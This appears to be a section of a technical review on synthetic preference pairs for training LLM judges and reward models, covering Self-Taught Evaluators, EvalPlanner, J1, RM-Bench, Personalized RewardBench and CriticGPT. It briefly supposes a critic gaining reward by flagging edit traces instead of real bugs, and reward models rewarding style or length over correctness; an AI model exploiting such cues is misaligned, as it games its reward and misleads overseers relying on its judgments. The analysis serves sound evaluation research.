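| Share of judgments that agree with the label | Chance that the pair survives |
|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 79% |
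| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong and that the judge identifies the truly better response 80% of the time. On a mislabeled pair, 20% of its judgments agree with the label. A pair is kept if at least one of 15 sampled judgments agrees with its label, so 96% of the mislabeled pairs are kept, and the share of wrong labels only falls from 10% to 9.7%. If the judge is right 95% of the time, the share falls to 5.6%.

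Each surviving pair contributes one judgment that agrees with its label. If the label is wrong, the filter discards the correct judgments and keeps one that justifies the wrong verdict. If the two responses are equally good, it keeps a judgment that favors the chosen one for a trivial reason, such as a preference for the phrase "percentage difference". The filter checks only the verdict, so it also keeps judgments that reach the correct verdict through bad reasoning.

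The filter removes only the pairs on which the judge almost never agrees with the label. Some of these are mislabeled, but others are correctly labeled and have faults that the judge can't detect, and those would be the most useful to learn from. The OffsetBias difficulty filter had the opposite bias, but neither filter can distinguish a hard pair from a mislabeled one.

Repeating the loop can help, because a judge that has become better at recognizing quality will reject more of the wrong labels in the next round. It can also do harm if the judge has learned to detect some trace of the altering prompt, because the judge will then agree with the labels more often and train on those judgments. RewardBench scores rose over five rounds, so the process didn't collapse, but most of the gain after the first round was in Chat Hard.

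### EvalPlanner: adding natural errors

EvalPlanner, a method by Saha and colleagues, reuses 17,588 of the WildChat pairs from Self-Taught Evaluators unchanged and adds 4,141 pairs based on MATH, a collection of competition problems with known answers. Mixtral solved each problem several times. A solution with the correct final answer became the chosen response, and one with an incorrect answer became the rejected response. Both came from the same prompt, so neither could show traces of an instruction the other wasn't given.

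EvalPlanner also changes how the judge learns. The judge first writes a plan for evaluating answers to the instruction, without seeing the responses, and then applies the plan to them. For each pair of responses, the researchers sample five plans and apply each one eight times, four with the responses in each order. After an initial round of imitation, they use direct preference optimization (DPO) to make reasoning that led to the right verdict more likely and reasoning that led to the wrong one less likely. Self-Taught Evaluators had discarded the wrong judgments.

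The resulting judge scored 93.9% on RewardBench, including 89.4% on Chat Hard and 95.5% on Reasoning. To compare the two kinds of pairs, Saha and colleagues also trained smaller versions of the judge on 2,500 prompts from each source:

| Training pairs | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-70B) | 97.2% | 70.2% | 82.8% | 86.0% |
| WildChat, altered instructions | 98.3% | 82.9% | 91.7% | 89.3% |
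| MATH, natural errors | 98.6% | 79.8% | 90.1% | 93.4% |

The judge trained on altered instructions and the judge trained on wrong solutions to mathematics problems both average about 90.5%. Each kind of pair helps most in the category that resembles it, but the mathematics pairs still raised the Chat Hard score by 9.6 points, about three quarters of the gain from altered instructions. The mathematics judge never saw a response to an altered instruction, so it can't have learned to recognize one. Most of the improvement in this experiment therefore seems to come from learning to evaluate carefully, which either kind of pair can teach.

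That conclusion may not apply to the original Self-Taught Evaluators, where natural errors from GSM8K left the Chat Hard score unchanged. That work used a weaker base model and easier problems, and it trained the judge only to imitate successful judgments. The training method clearly matters. With the MATH pairs held fixed, a judge trained to give only a verdict scored 86.2% on RewardBench. A judge trained to imitate successful plans and reasoning scored 86.8%, and further training with DPO raised that to 90.5%.

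### J1: the same pairs with reinforcement learning

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the same synthetic data, including the rejected responses, but replaced DPO with reinforcement learning. They describe the data as about 17,000 WildChat pairs and 5,000 MATH pairs. The judge writes several judgments of each pair, and each judgment earns a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. Training then makes judgments more likely if their reward is above their group's average. Every pair appears in both orders to discourage the judge from favoring one position.

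With this change, a pair has no effect if all the judgments in its group are right, because none beats the average. Self-Taught Evaluators would have kept such an easy pair as a full training example. A pair that the judge always gets wrong has no effect under either method. The reward still comes from the constructed label, so training rewards wrong verdicts when that label is wrong.

| Benchmark | Untrained Llama-3.3-70B | EvalPlanner | J1 |
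|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.4% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 69.5% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| JudgeBench | 48.6% | 56.6% | 60.0% |
| FollowBenchEval | 52.2% | 65.4% | 69.3% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, checkable answers | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.9% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 65.9% | 65.6% | 66.3% |

Unlike the Self-Taught Evaluator, J1 improved substantially on JudgeBench, so judges trained on constructed pairs can get better at finding natural errors. Longer reasoning in general doesn't explain the gain, because Llama 70B trained on 800,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored only 46.0%. But J1's training data also included natural errors from MATH, and Whitehouse and colleagues trained every version of J1 on the full mixture, so their results don't show whether the altered instructions contributed.

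Among the smaller models, results depended heavily on the training method. An 8-billion-parameter EvalPlanner scored 30.2% on JudgeBench, slightly below the 32.3% of its untrained base model. J1 reached 42.0% with the same base model and data. Data that seem to teach a judge only how the rejected responses were made can apparently teach it more under a different training method.

Training again did little to improve predictions of human preferences. The large J1 judge gained only 0.4 points on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Part of the reason is that these votes are hard to predict, and even DeepSeek-R1 scored just 68.0%. The training pairs also contain little information about taste. They teach the judge to prefer relevant answers to irrelevant ones and correct solutions to incorrect ones, while voters often choose between two answers that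 are both relevant and correct.

### Corrupted web text in self-improving pretraining

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) use constructed pairs in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from raw text before it learns to follow instructions. A small model reads the start of a document and writes several 128-token continuations. A judge compares them, and the small model learns to write more like the winners.

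A web page has no instruction to alter, so the researchers corrupted the text itself to make the judge's training pairs. The chosen continuation is the next 128 tokens of the original document. For the rejected one, they gave Llama-3.3-70B the beginning and the true continuation, and asked for a version that must "closely resemble" the original but contain "some factual inaccuracies or unsafe content". Including each pair in both orders gave 75,432 training examples for a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B. The two texts in a pair no longer share an author, because people wrote most of the originals and a model wrote the rejected versions.

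The task was surprisingly hard for untrained models. The 8B model chose the original between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the type of text. Llama-3.3-70B, which had written the corruptions, chose it 66% to 85% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the 8B model exceeded 90% on held-out pairs. It is unlikely to have more factual knowledge than a 70B model, so it had probably learned something about the form of the corrupted text.

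Tan and colleagues report that the untrained judges tended to favor continuations that felt complete over ones that fit the context better, and that training corrected this. They interpret the change as the judge learning to value coherence. But an original continuation stops after exactly 128 tokens, often mid-sentence, while the corruption prompt specifies neither a length nor an abrupt ending. If Llama tended to finish its last sentence, the complete continuation would usually be the corrupted one, and the judge could raise its score by choosing the text that breaks off. The paper doesn't test this possibility.

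Such a rule would help little during pretraining, because the small model's continuations all have the same 128-token limit. The judge was still useful there. In an experiment with eight continuations per document, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 72.1% of the time. The average score on standard benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 49.6%, so the judge must have been picking up some real differences in quality.

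Training with this judge still gave worse results than training with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that was prompted to judge without special training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the win rate was 84.3% and the benchmark average was 51.1%. GPT-OSS-120B also did the final grading, which favors the model trained on its judgments, but the benchmark scores don't depend on that grading and were also higher with the prompted judge. Tan and colleagues used the prompted judge for their main results on quality and factuality, and kept the judge trained on corrupted text for the safety experiments.

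## RM-Bench: factual errors inserted into a model's own responses

The corrupted web text paired human writing with a model's edits. If a model also wrote the original, both versions can have the same author. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built part of *RM-Bench*, a test for reward models, this way. One aim was to remove the authorship cues found in earlier benchmarks such as RewardBench.

In RM-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote most of the responses on both sides, but only the chat errors are injected:

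| Domain | Prompts | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o's answer | The same answer with factual errors inserted by GPT-4o |
| Math | 529 | A correct attempt by GPT-4o | An incorrect attempt by GPT-4o |
| Code | 228 | A correct attempt by GPT-4o | An incorrect attempt by GPT-4o |
| Safety, harmless prompts | 157 | GPT-4o's answer | GPT-4o's refusal under an over-cautious system prompt |
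| Safety, harmful prompts | 284 | GPT-4o's refusal | An answer from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B |

For chat, the researchers kept 519 prompts that call for factual knowledge. GPT-4o answered them, and a second prompt had it insert errors into its answers. People then checked that the original was accurate and that the edited version contained an error, and dropped the prompt if either check failed. Most of the prompts failed at least one check. The paper's text reports 183 surviving chat items, but its table of statistics lists 129. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) also gives 129.

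The math and code errors are mistakes GPT-4o made while trying to solve the problems. It attempted each problem several times, and RM-Bench used an answer key or unit tests (small programs that check code) to select one correct and one incorrect attempt.

The safety pairs depart furthest from the ideal of having one model write both responses, since the 284 pairs for harmful prompts each combine responses from two different models. In the other 157 pairs, the system prompt tells GPT-4o to begin its refusals with a set apology, which is an obvious artifact of the perturbation. But a reward model can't do well by penalizing every refusal, because refusing is correct for the harmful prompts.

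### One wrong word and seven extra ones

The paper's opening example concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. It illustrates quantum superposition, the idea that something can be in two states at once. Entanglement is a different phenomenon, in which two particles are linked so that the state of one affects the other. A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave three responses these scores:

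| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct, with the word "superposition" | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" instead | 4.47 |
| The wrong sentence plus a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

The benchmark counts only which response scores higher, so the reward model gets the first comparison right and the second one wrong. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 0.01 gives the correct response barely more than a 50% chance of being better, and a deficit of 0.18 gives it about a 46% chance. The seven extra words changed the score 19 times as much as the error did. The added clause is reasonable, so a small bonus for it might be fair, but the problem is that the error barely lowered the score.

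In the longer versions, the correct and wrong responses differ by more than one word. In another version of this example, the correct plain-text response has 51 words and mentions that Schrödinger was Austrian and devised the experiment in 1935, while the wrong one has 42 words and omits both facts. A reward model could score the correct response higher for its detail without detecting the error.

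### Three styles and nine comparisons

Liu and colleagues also wanted to measure how much style affects a reward model. GPT-4o's original responses are detailed and use Markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold type. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the formatting to get a plain version, then summarize the plain version to get a concise one. Each prompt has three chosen and three rejected responses, which make nine comparisons.

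The table sorts these nine comparisons into three groups. The numbers show how much longer (+) or shorter (−) the chosen response is than the rejected one, calculated from the paper's average token counts for chat.

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: plain | Rejected: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal, 0 | Hard, −366 | Hard, −449 |
| **Chosen: plain** | Easy, +311 | Normal, −55 | Hard, −138 |
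| **Chosen: Markdown** | Easy, +383 | Easy, +17 | Normal, −66 |

Easy accuracy is the average over the three cells where the correct response has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy is the average over the three cells where the styles match, and hard accuracy is the average over the three where the wrong response is more elaborate. A reward model that always chose the more elaborate response and guessed when the styles matched would score 100% on easy, 50% on normal and 0% on hard.

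A simple model helps in reading the three numbers together. Suppose that the margin between the correct and the wrong response varies normally with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is $m$ when the styles match, and a more elaborate style adds $b$ to a response's score. Then

$$\text{Easy} = \Phi(m+b), \qquad \text{Normal} = \Phi(m), \qquad \text{Hard} = \Phi(m-b),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Inverting these formulas gives a rough measure of the reward model's sensitivity to substance and of its bias toward style:

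$$m = \Phi^{-1}(\text{Normal}), \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(\text{Easy}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{Hard})\big].$$

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Substance, *m* | Style, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (tested 2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.46 | −0.16 |
| RM-R1, 32B (2025) | 89.5% | 85.4% | 76.7% | 1.05 | 0.26 |
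| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 1.64 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Skywork's 2024 data (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| The same with reweighted data (2026) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The first row shows the reward model with the best overall result among the nearly 40 in the original paper. It averaged 70.1% but scored below chance on the hard comparisons, with 28.4% on math and 30.7% on code. By the rough measure above, style influenced its choices about as much as substance did.

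The best scores are now far higher. *ReasonGRM* (2025) lists an average of 83.9% for RM-R1, a reasoning judge. A different Liu and colleagues, at Skywork, reached 92.8%, and 96.0% with an experimental version that also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed. *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives a general language model a packaged procedure for evaluating responses, scores 91.5% with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

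Older training data still produces a preference for style. Wang and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's 2024 mix, and it scored 42.4% on hard comparisons. They then estimated how each training pair affected the losses on the three RM-Bench splits, and gave more weight to pairs that would improve hard accuracy at the expense of easy accuracy. Retraining with these weights raised hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered easy accuracy by 14.0, with little change on normal comparisons. This removed much of the model's preference for style but did not make it better at finding errors.

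A high hard score can also result from a bias against long answers. When Wang and colleagues weighted the pairs by length alone, hard accuracy rose to 72.0%, but easy accuracy fell to 46.3% and the RewardBench 2 score dropped by 9.4 points. The reward model had apparently learned to penalize long answers. SOLAR, a chat model in the 2024 comparison, also did better on hard than on easy.

Gains since 2024 have been larger on math and code than on chat. RM-R1 scores 91.8% on math and 74.1% on code, compared with 60.6% and 54.5% for the best model of 2024, while its chat score is 74.2%, compared with 69.5%. Most of its advantage is therefore in finding the natural errors in math and code, rather than the errors injected into chat responses. It can recheck a calculation by reasoning, but to spot a false fact it has to know the right one. The two models also differ in size and training, so the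 type of error may not explain the whole difference. The chat scores may also be low because some of the labels are wrong.

### Disputed labels

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in RM-Bench and six other benchmarks. They ran 114 models on every item and flagged the items where stronger models were more likely to reject the official answer. GPT-5.4 then reviewed the arguments on both sides. Across all seven benchmarks, it judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabeled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

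| RM-Bench domain | Easy, flagged | Normal, flagged | Hard, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15% | 13% | 32% |
| Code | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Math | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Safety | 6% | 5% | 5% |

All three chat columns use the same prompts and injected errors, so the jump to 32% must come from the change in style. A hard chat comparison often pairs a 40-token summary with a full answer that contains a mistake. Under the official labels, the mistake always counts for more than the missing detail, but the stronger models often prefer the longer answer. It isn't clear that this preference is a bias in these cases.

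Summarizing can also remove the error. In one chat item about the sorting algorithm Timsort, the two concise responses differ only in their last words, where the chosen one mentions "a merge sort-like approach" and the rejected one "a divide-and-conquer approach". Merge sort is a divide-and-conquer method, so neither is wrong. Natural errors have labeling problems too. Land and Bikel set aside 66 code and 54 math comparisons because the models' most common verdict was a tie or invalid. In one of these, both responses correctly conclude that a function is even.

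If every flagged label were wrong, a perfect judge would score 68% on hard chat comparisons and about 87% on the hard split as a whole. The experimental Skywork model scores 93.5%. Land and Bikel tested the standard 8B version, which matched the flagged labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. They suspect that benchmark items leaked into its training data or that its developers tuned it too closely to public benchmarks, but they couldn't check because Skywork hasn't released the data. The model may well be good, but its RM-Bench score probably overstates its quality.

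### A length gap in the injected errors

The paper's token counts provide a simple check for artifacts. Each cell gives the average token count of the chosen responses, followed by that of the rejected responses.

| Domain | Source of the rejected response | Concise | Plain | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Injected errors | 40 / 40 | 351 / 406 | 423 / 489 |
| Math | Natural errors | 319 / 321 | 500 / 504 | 720 / 720 |
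| Code | Natural errors | 503 / 488 | 628 / 623 | 664 / 658 |
| Safety | System prompt or second model | 25 / 29 | 172 / 183 | 385 / 438 |

In chat, the responses with injected errors are about 16% longer than the correct ones, both in plain text and in Markdown. In math and code, where the responses are sampled, the lengths differ by less than 1% in these two styles. We would expect this if inserting errors adds text, while sampling produces correct and wrong responses in the same way. The comparison is only suggestive, because chat also differs from math and code in subject, and the human check may have favored longer edits with more obvious errors. The chat average also doesn't describe every pair, since the wrong response is shorter in the Schrödinger example.

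The counts also don't show that any reward model uses the gap. If one does, the gap should slightly lower its chat score if it favors long answers, as most reward models do, even when the styles match. It should raise the score of a model that favors short answers. SOLAR fits this pattern, since it had the highest chat score (78.6%) of the 20 best models in 2024 but was near chance on math and code.

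The reweighting experiment suggests that the effect is small. It almost eliminated the Gemma model's preference for style in chat, moving easy accuracy from 90.5% to 65.5% and hard accuracy from 29.9% to 65.9%. If the length gap had been causing many mistakes in comparisons with matching styles, normal accuracy should have risen too, but it only went from 73.2% to 74.3%. The concise responses would allow a more direct test because the chosen and rejected versions both average 40 tokens, but normal accuracy combines them with the two longer styles.

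Training on pairs like these makes the risk greater, because a reward model could reduce its loss by preferring the shorter of two similar responses. Equal length in math and code doesn't rule out other cues. A wrong solution might contain more hedging or more changes of direction, but those cues would come from mistakes the generating model ordinarily makes, and could also appear when the reward model is used.

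Liu and colleagues acknowledge that biases other than length and Markdown also matter. One reward model they tried strongly preferred code that came with no explanation, and they suspect that phrases such as "think step by step" might also affect scores.

### Overlap and paraphrase checks in Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, tests for artifacts directly. It has 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the particular user wanted from an answer. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen response that follows the list and a rejected response that deliberately avoids it. Both responses come from the same model under opposite instructions, much as in RLCD.

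The goal was for the two responses to differ only in how well they suit the user. On a five-point scale, human raters gave the chosen responses 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the user's wishes and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5. The rejected responses also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so they are somewhat worse in general. This may help explain how reward models given no information about the user can choose correctly up to 76% of the time. Ma and colleagues attribute this accuracy to overlap between personal wishes and common standards of quality.

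They checked for artifacts in three ways. The first used ROUGE, a family of word-overlap measures that run from 0 to 1. ROUGE-1 is based on single words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

| Texts compared | Measure | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected responses | ROUGE-1 | 0.389 | 0.411 | 0.412 |
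| Chosen and rejected responses | ROUGE-L | 0.243 | 0.257 | 0.257 |
| User's list and chosen response | ROUGE-1 | 0.317 | 0.303 | 0.338 |
| User's list and rejected response | ROUGE-1 | 0.179 | 0.175 | 0.210 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the paired responses are close in style and differ mainly in whether they follow the list. The first conclusion needs a baseline, such as the overlap between two ordinary answers to the same question, which they don't give. The second has another possible explanation, because Gemini was given the list when it wrote the chosen response and may have copied some of the words, as LLaMA apparently did with RLCD's descriptions. A judge given the list could then pick the right response by matching words.

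For the second check, a narrower version of the response-only test, Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell chosen from rejected responses by style alone. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and was right 61.4% to 65.0% of the time. The other used five features, including length, average sentence length and punctuation, and was right 62.4% to 64.9% of the time. The researchers take these results as evidence that style doesn't reliably reveal the label.

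But guessing would give 50%, so there is a detectable difference in style. The figures may also understate it. If a classifier labels one response at a time, as the description suggests, its task is harder than a reward model's, which is to choose between two. Suppose that the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected responses follow normal distributions with equal spread, with means $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

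$$P(\text{one response labeled correctly}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right), \qquad P(\text{correct choice between two}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

if the two scores in a pair are independent. An accuracy of 61% to 65% on single responses corresponds to about 66% to 71% on pairs, which is as good as many of the reward models in the paper. The classifiers had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own pairs. Their success shows that a reward model could learn to use style here, but not that existing ones do.

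The third check addresses existing reward models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrased every response, with instructions to change the vocabulary and sentence structure but keep the meaning. Six reward models then scored the new versions:

| Reward model | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 1B | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 59.5% | 58.3% |
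| InternLM2, 7B | 68.0% | 67.1% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 59.7% | 60.0% |

No score changed by more than 2.1 points, so these models probably weren't relying on exact wording. However, several of the original scores don't match the paper's main results. The 8B Skywork model averages 68.5% there, and the 20B InternLM2 model 65.9%. These gaps of more than six points are larger than any effect of the paraphrasing, and the paper doesn't explain them.

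Ma and colleagues also report that paraphrasing lowered the ROUGE-1 overlap between chosen and rejected responses from 0.404 to 0.344, and say that this removed any fingerprint of a template. But words that both responses share can't reveal which one is chosen. They don't report rerunning the style classifiers on the paraphrased text, which would show whether the differences between the responses became harder to detect.

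Paraphrasing would miss any artifact that survives a change of wording. A faithful paraphrase of a long response is usually long too, so most of the length gap in RM-Bench would probably remain. The order of the points and the amount of detail would also stay the same, as would patterns in content, such as a tendency to turn to technical matters in responses that avoid the user's wishes. Even the original word choice may leave traces, since Sun and colleagues could usually still identify which model wrote a response after another model had rephrased it. The paraphrasing model also adds patterns of its own, which RATE tries to correct for by rewriting responses twice so that the rewriter's effects cancel.

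## CriticGPT: bugs inserted into model-written code

To train CriticGPT, a model that reviews code, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). CriticGPT reads a question and an answer and writes comments on the answer's faults. In RM-Bench's chat pairs, by contrast, GPT-4o inserted errors into its own answers.

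A human inserts the bugs, so the altered lines have a different author from the code around them. The reward model scores critiques of the code, not the code itself. Each preference pair consists of two critiques of the same buggy program, so the perturbed text is part of the prompt. An artifact in the code can't by itself separate the chosen critique from the rejected one, because features that both share cancel out in the Bradley-Terry loss. The artifact could still matter indirectly, because if inserted lines tend to look out of place, a critic can earn a high reward by commenting on whichever line looks out of place, even if it would miss the same fault in code that nobody had edited.

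### From a working function to a ranked critique

In the paper's illustration, a user asks for a function that makes a list of `n` lists. ChatGPT's code returns `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, which creates `n` separate empty lists. The contractor changes this to `[[]] * n`, which repeats a single list `n` times. The two results look identical when printed, but with `n = 3`, appending 1 to the first list now gives `[[1], [1], [1]]`, because all three are the same list. The contractor then explains the bug as if they had found it in code review, which serves as a "gold critique".

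The researchers collected these bugs adversarially. Contractors had access to a critic model and were supposed to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. If it kept finding the bug, they tried a trickier one. If the critic finds a bug with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the bug passes with probability $1-p^3$, which is 88% for a bug that the critic finds half the time and 27% for one that it finds 90% of the time. The rule mainly screens out bugs that the critic almost always finds. OpenAI didn't enforce the rule strictly, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critics and the research team. They updated the contractors' critic twice, so many bugs were chosen to fool ChatGPT and many others to fool an early CriticGPT.

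The same contractor next compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models plus the gold critique. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the inserted bug, missed other severe problems, and contained nitpicks or made-up problems. They also gave each an overall rating. The reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and PPO trained a GPT-4-family model to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

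The finished CriticGPT usually uses a search to produce its critique. The search repeatedly forces the model to quote another piece of the code and comment on it, which produces 28 candidate critiques. It scores each candidate by adding a bonus for each quoted passage to the reward model's score, then picks the highest. A larger bonus gives more thorough critiques but more false complaints.

### Training without inserted bugs

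McAleese and colleagues give several reasons not to take the simpler approach of ranking critiques of ordinary ChatGPT answers. Many ordinary answers contain no serious fault, so critiques of them teach little about finding one. If there is a fault, the contractor may not know about it and so can't tell that a critique missed it. Contractors may also be unable to verify an obscure complaint, and may end up rating style. With a known reference bug, they can start by checking whether the critique mentions it, which is much easier.

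Agreement among raters supports this argument. Contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique had caught the reference bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better when they had a reference bug than when they judged critiques of ordinary low-rated code.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without inserted bugs, using only comparisons between critiques of unmodified code. These critics did far worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that low agreement among raters produced a worse reward model. The evidence is thin because GPT-4 did the grading instead of people and the paper gives no figures. Leaving out the tampered code also removes the reference bugs, the gold critiques, and a supply of code that is certain to contain a fault. It may also have left less training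 data. The paper describes the large majority of its data as tampered, though its token counts imply about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones. The experiment supports using inserted bugs, but it doesn't show which of their advantages mattered.

### The tampering discriminators

An appendix to the paper describes something close to a direct test for perturbation artifacts. The researchers trained discriminators, language models that read code and predict whether someone has tampered with it, partly to confirm that there was no trivial way to detect the inserted bugs.

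The researchers measured the discriminators' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on tampered code and on untampered code, so guessing scores 50%. The discriminators' pretraining compute ranged from one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's to the full amount. Small models did poorly, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. The paper plots these accuracies as a curve but doesn't give the numbers.

The small models' difficulty is reassuring because inserted bugs can have very crude artifacts, which a small model could quickly learn to spot. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) points out that GPT-4 sometimes wrote variable names and values that refer to the bug, including a string that begins "bug introduction". The bug-insertion prompt in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) has to forbid the model from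 leaving the original correct code in comments.

Discriminators could have used even length as a cue for tampering. Tampered answers in CriticGPT's training data average 396 tokens, compared with 313 for unmodified ones. The questions paired with tampered answers are also longer, so the contractors may have worked on longer tasks. But the small models' trouble suggests that length was not a reliable cue in the discriminators' own data.

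The improvement with scale is harder to interpret. A larger model understands code better and may be finding the bugs. It may also be better at noticing that one line doesn't match the style of the rest, as a human edit to ChatGPT's code might not. These two abilities would give the same answers on the discriminators' task and different answers elsewhere:

| Code | A model that detects bugs | A model that detects edits |
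|---|---|---|
| Working code, unedited | Clean | Clean |
| Inserted bug | Tampered | Tampered |
| ChatGPT's own bug | Tampered | Clean |
| Harmless human edit | Clean | Tampered |

McAleese and colleagues had a collection of ChatGPT's own bugs but don't report how the discriminators classified them. They also didn't collect harmless edits. They trained the discriminators on a lot of additional good and bad code from other sources, which should have encouraged the discriminators to look for bugs. But they chose the data mixture that gave the best accuracy at detecting tampering, which could also have favored discriminators that relied on traces of editing.

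A discriminator's accuracy alone could show that it does more than detect bugs only if that accuracy were very high. Some of the "untampered" code contains natural bugs. If 20% of it does, a discriminator that detects every bug and ignores all signs of editing would correctly classify 100% of the tampered code and 80% of the untampered code, for a balanced accuracy of 90%. A higher score would mean that the discriminator was using something besides the presence of a bug.

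The discriminators also gave the critics a point of comparison. Saunders and colleagues, in earlier work on critiques, had suggested that a model may recognize a poor answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it, and that the gap between a discriminator and a critic would measure this. In the CriticGPT experiments, critics often found bugs that discriminators missed. On the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. This is some evidence against the worry that critics only look for signs of editing, because a model trained to detect tampering had failed on these cases.

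### Inserted and detected bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on two sets of code. Human Inserted Bugs are held-out examples of the contractors' edits. Human Detected Bugs are ChatGPT's own mistakes, taken from answers that a contractor had scored low and in which they had pointed out a clear problem.

| | Human Inserted Bugs | Human Detected Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A contractor's edit | ChatGPT's own error |
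| Selection | A critic should miss it at least once in three tries | A person had already caught it |
| Difficulty for people | Harder | Easier |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| Raters preferring CriticGPT's critique to a person's | Over 80% | 63% |

People write better critiques of the detected bugs, so CriticGPT's critiques are compared with stronger ones there. The drop from over 80% to 63% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that CriticGPT is worse at natural bugs. On the same set, raters also preferred CriticGPT to ordinary ChatGPT 63% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). They preferred critiques by people with CriticGPT's help to those by unassisted people 60% of the time.

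There is more direct evidence that the critic adapted to the inserted bugs. Without the search, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was greater on inserted bugs than on detected ones, and McAleese and colleagues report that it "learns to omit many types of error" that were rarer among the inserted bugs. On detected bugs it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, which they attribute partly to CriticGPT's greater caution and partly to ChatGPT's larger training budget. Compared with a version of ChatGPT trained on a more similar scale, CriticGPT found more of the real problems in code with detected bugs and made fewer false complaints. Training mostly on inserted bugs therefore improved the critic on natural bugs but narrowed the kinds of error it reported.

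This result is limited because the set of detected bugs includes only mistakes that a contractor noticed, and people most need a critic for the mistakes they miss. The same problem affects the evaluation of OpenAI's later code reviewer, which can search a whole repository and run code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for deployment. They measured how many known bugs the new reviewer found at different computing budgets, and acknowledge that their test set includes only issues that people had already identified.

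Two further experiments by McAleese and colleagues used natural errors that nobody had caught. One took answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly for tasks other than coding, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated answers without critiques, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged and a confident critique can sway a reviewer. Still, these errors were very different from bugs edited into Python.

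In the other experiment, the researchers sampled many solutions to hard competition problems and used test suites to find one that passed and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code, and critiques didn't help them significantly. The critic was an early version without the search, and the researchers suspect that a single critique wasn't enough to offset the amount of sampling needed to find the solutions. The result still shows that the critic's skill at finding bugs that contractors had inserted didn't carry over to the hardest natural ones.

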